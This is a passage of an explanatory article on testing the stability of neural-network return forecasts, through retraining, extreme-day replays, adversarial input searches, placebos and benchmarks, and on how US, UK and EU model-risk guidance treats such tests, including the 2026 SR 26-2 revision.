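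A low flip rate doesn't show that the forecasts are any good, since a constant forecast passes this part of the test perfectly.

### Retraining on other samples

To measure retraining disagreement, the firm can draw ten training samples from its history and train the network on each one with at least two random seeds. Each sample should consist of whole quarters drawn at random with replacement, instead of single days, so that the days within a volatile period stay together.

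The differences between seeds within a sample give the seed variance. The differences between the samples' average forecasts mostly reflect the choice of data, but they also contain some seed noise:

variance of the averages = sampling variance + seed variance / number of seeds

In the earlier example, the standard deviation was 0.09% for sampling error and 0.05% for seed error. With two seeds per sample, the averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.097%, and subtracting half the seed variance from their variance would bring the standard deviation back to 0.09%. Ten samples give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about a quarter of its value.

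These samples all come from one history. As Cohen and colleagues point out, nobody can observe what would have happened in the market under different circumstances. Ten networks can produce very similar forecasts because every sample contains the same relationship, which may disappear next year.

### Replaying extreme days

The firm should also run the model on past crashes and rebounds, after retraining it without those periods so that it can't have memorised them. The replay should continue until the shock has left the input window, because rolling standardisation can change the forecasts again when the shock drops out. Multiplying the historical moves by 1.5 or 2 shows how the model behaves outside the range of its training data.

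Replaying past extreme market moves through a model can expose an absurd forecast, such as a 20% daily gain, or a position far above the firm's limits. It provides little evidence about accuracy because such moves are rare. If returns follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, ten years of daily data contain about eight moves of more than five standard deviations. A model that picks the market's direction at random after each of the eight has a 14% chance of being right at least six times.

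### Searching for harmful but ordinary-looking inputs

Inputs that look normal can also lead to bad trades. Deza, Travers and colleagues searched for such inputs in a trading system for eight S&P 500 stocks in *Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems* (2021). A recurrent network forecast the return from each day's opening to its close, using past returns and 13 measures of Twitter posts, such as their average sentiment. The search used the gradient to find the most influential measures and altered them step by step, keeping each within its historical range.

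The table shows the results for Charter Communications when the search pushed the forecasts upwards. The stricter rule was to buy only if the forecast was at least one standard deviation above the recent average return.

| Trading rule | Inputs | Days with a trade | Average return per trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on any positive forecast | Original | 40.0% | 0.32% |
| Buy on any positive forecast | Altered | 74.7% | 0.17% |
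| Stricter rule | Original | 7.4% | 0.73% |
| Stricter rule | Altered | 26.3% | 0.27% |

Deza and colleagues emphasise the fall in the average return, but the extra trades did not lose money overall. Under the simpler rule, the profit per day was about 0.13% in both cases (40.0% × 0.32% and 74.7% × 0.17%). Under the stricter rule, it rose slightly, from 0.05% to 0.07%. However, if each purchase and each sale costs 0.05%, the extra trades reduce the simpler rule's daily profit by about 40%. These percentages come from only 95 test days.

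Forecast error did not reliably predict the effect on trading. Shifting the average forecast in either direction increased the error for both BorgWarner and Autodesk. Under the simpler rule, BorgWarner went from a 4.3% gain to a loss of more than 4%, while Autodesk's loss shrank from 11.3% to about 8%.

A combination of inputs can be unrealistic even when each input is within its historical range. Many of the 13 measures describe the same posts, so raising the average positive score without changing the number of positive posts may produce a combination that is very unlikely to occur. Someone who knows the data has to judge whether each harmful case is plausible.

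### Placebo series and simple benchmarks

For a placebo test, the firm repeats its whole process, including the choice of settings, on 19 series of returns with random signs. The model passes if the real series gives the best of the 20 results. A model with no skill has a 1 in 20 chance of passing, so if a firm tests 20 such models separately, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

Passing a placebo test doesn't prove that the forecasts are profitable. With trade-by-trade data, a model can beat every placebo by predicting the jumps between buying and selling prices. Random signs remove this pattern from the placebos, but nobody can trade on it. Küçükoğlu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Beat the Random Walk?*, makes the general point that a detectable pattern may not remain profitable after trading costs and changes in the market.

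The last step is to run the no-change forecast and a linear regression on the same data. The no-change forecast is a benchmark for accuracy only, since it never reacts to an input error. The regression is a benchmark for both accuracy and stability, since the same errors can reverse the sign of its forecasts. If they reverse the sign of 3% of the regression's forecasts and 15% of the network's, the network has to be accurate enough to make up for the difference.

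Proving that it is more accurate takes much longer than measuring the flip rates. If the network's forecast adds ΔR² to the regression's out-of-sample R², the t-statistic for the improvement after n independent forecasts is roughly

√(n × ΔR²)

An improvement of 0.2 percentage points takes 2,000 forecasts, or eight years of daily data, to reach a t-statistic of 2. The difference between flip rates of 3% and 15% is clear after one year.

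Simple benchmarks can be hard to beat. Cohen and colleagues describe Ruf and Wang's tests of methods for hedging options. The benchmark was the number of shares given by the standard Black–Scholes formula, multiplied by 0.9 for options to buy and 1.1 for options to sell. With daily adjustment, this rule outperformed 14 of 16 models, including every supervised neural network. The tests left out trading costs, and hedging differs from forecasting returns.

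Cohen and colleagues also explain why a neural network needs this testing more than a handcrafted formula does. The formula has few inputs, its output usually changes smoothly, and analysts understand how a wrong input affects it. A network's output can change sharply, and by different amounts in different conditions. Tools that explain a finished network can give a false sense of security, because many of their explanations are unstable. This comparison covers typical cases, mostly from option pricing.

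### What US bank regulators asked for

For fifteen years, US regulators asked banks for tests of this kind. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. They told banks to use sensitivity analysis "where appropriate" to check that small changes in inputs move the output only within an expected range, and warned that unexpectedly large changes in the output "can indicate an unstable model" (Federal Reserve and OCC, 2011). They also advised changing several inputs at once, trying extreme values and repeating the checks periodically.

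If a test showed that a model was unstable, managers were to consider changing it, relying on it less, limiting its use or developing a new approach. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), asked for testing to show that a model is "accurate, robust, and stable". Neither the letter nor the guidance it accompanied gave a numerical threshold for an unexpectedly large change, so each bank had to set its own.

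On April 17, 2026, the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance still describes validation, monitoring and a critical assessment of inputs as good practice. But the complete text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, does not mention sensitivity analysis, small input changes or unstable models.

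| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Small input changes | Sensitivity analysis where appropriate | Not mentioned |
| Extreme inputs | Tests over a wide range, including extreme values | Not mentioned, though outlier analysis is an option |
| Comparison with other models | Part of ongoing monitoring | An option |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
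| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Excluded |

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

A bank can still run every test described above and count it as part of assessing its inputs, but the guidance no longer prompts it to. The methods SR 26-2 does name, such as back-testing and out-of-sample testing, mainly measure accuracy, which can stay almost the same while noise reverses many signs. A bank could therefore use all of them and still miss serious instability.

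### Which forecasting models the guidance covers

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. A conventional neural network that forecasts returns meets this definition. A language model that produces the same forecast falls outside the guidance, because the regulators excluded generative and agentic AI (systems that can act with some independence) as "novel and rapidly evolving". If a language model converts news into numbers and a conventional network forecasts from them, the exclusion presumably applies only to the language model.

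Pretrained time-series models are harder to classify. Kronos samples price paths much as a language model generates text, but its output is entirely numerical. Models that produce quantiles directly look more like conventional forecasters. SR 26-2 does not define generative AI, so two banks could reasonably classify the same model differently.

In a February 2026 article published by GARP, an association for risk managers, Krishan Sharma warned against treating advanced AI systems purely as software. Software checks rely on a program behaving consistently, so they may not detect unstable outputs.

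In November 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework that applies mainly to generative and agentic AI and covers banks' market activities. The framework uses the term "super intelligence", the US government's new name for AI. It suggests judging a system by the consequences of failure rather than its technical sophistication, so a simple program that can trade may need stricter controls than an advanced one that only drafts documents. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring may cover both average performance and rare but harmful events. The framework creates no new requirements for banks.

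### Rules in the UK and for investment firms

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority used a broader definition of a model in SS1/23, its 2023 principles for banks that use their own approved models to calculate capital requirements. The definition includes qualitative outputs, and the 2023 text does not exclude generative AI. A language model that rates shares as "buy" or "sell" could therefore count as a model.

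Most hedge funds and asset managers are not banks, so this guidance doesn't apply to them directly. EU rules that took effect in January 2018 required investment firms to test trading algorithms before using them. Firms also had to stress-test their systems every year at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. The stress test shows whether a system can cope with a busy market, but a system could pass it even if its forecasts change sign after a tiny data error.

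### The dispute over lighter guidance

The OCC (2026) presented the April change as part of its effort to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examinations on risk. That aim is reasonable for forecasting models, because a flip rate that would ruin a daily trader may hardly matter to a monthly one. Detailed rules for AI could also become outdated quickly. According to *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026), regulators have signalled that rapid progress makes definitive guidance impractical, but banks still have to deal with the risks.

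An opinion article in American Banker accepts that SR 11-7 suited language models badly and slowed their careful use, but objects that regulators stopped applying it to these models without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors the models, and the bank has no agreed standard to prepare for. Regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). The OCC's November framework gives examiners some of the questions they lack, but the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that regulators also planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI.

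The need for flexibility is a better argument against fixed limits than against sensitivity analysis itself. Under SR 11-7, banks were expected to do the analysis only where appropriate and could decide what result was acceptable, so the guidance already allowed for different uses. Rerunning a finished model on disturbed data takes little computation compared with training it. Retraining it dozens of times can take a lot, and a bank could reasonably reserve that for the models that control the most money.
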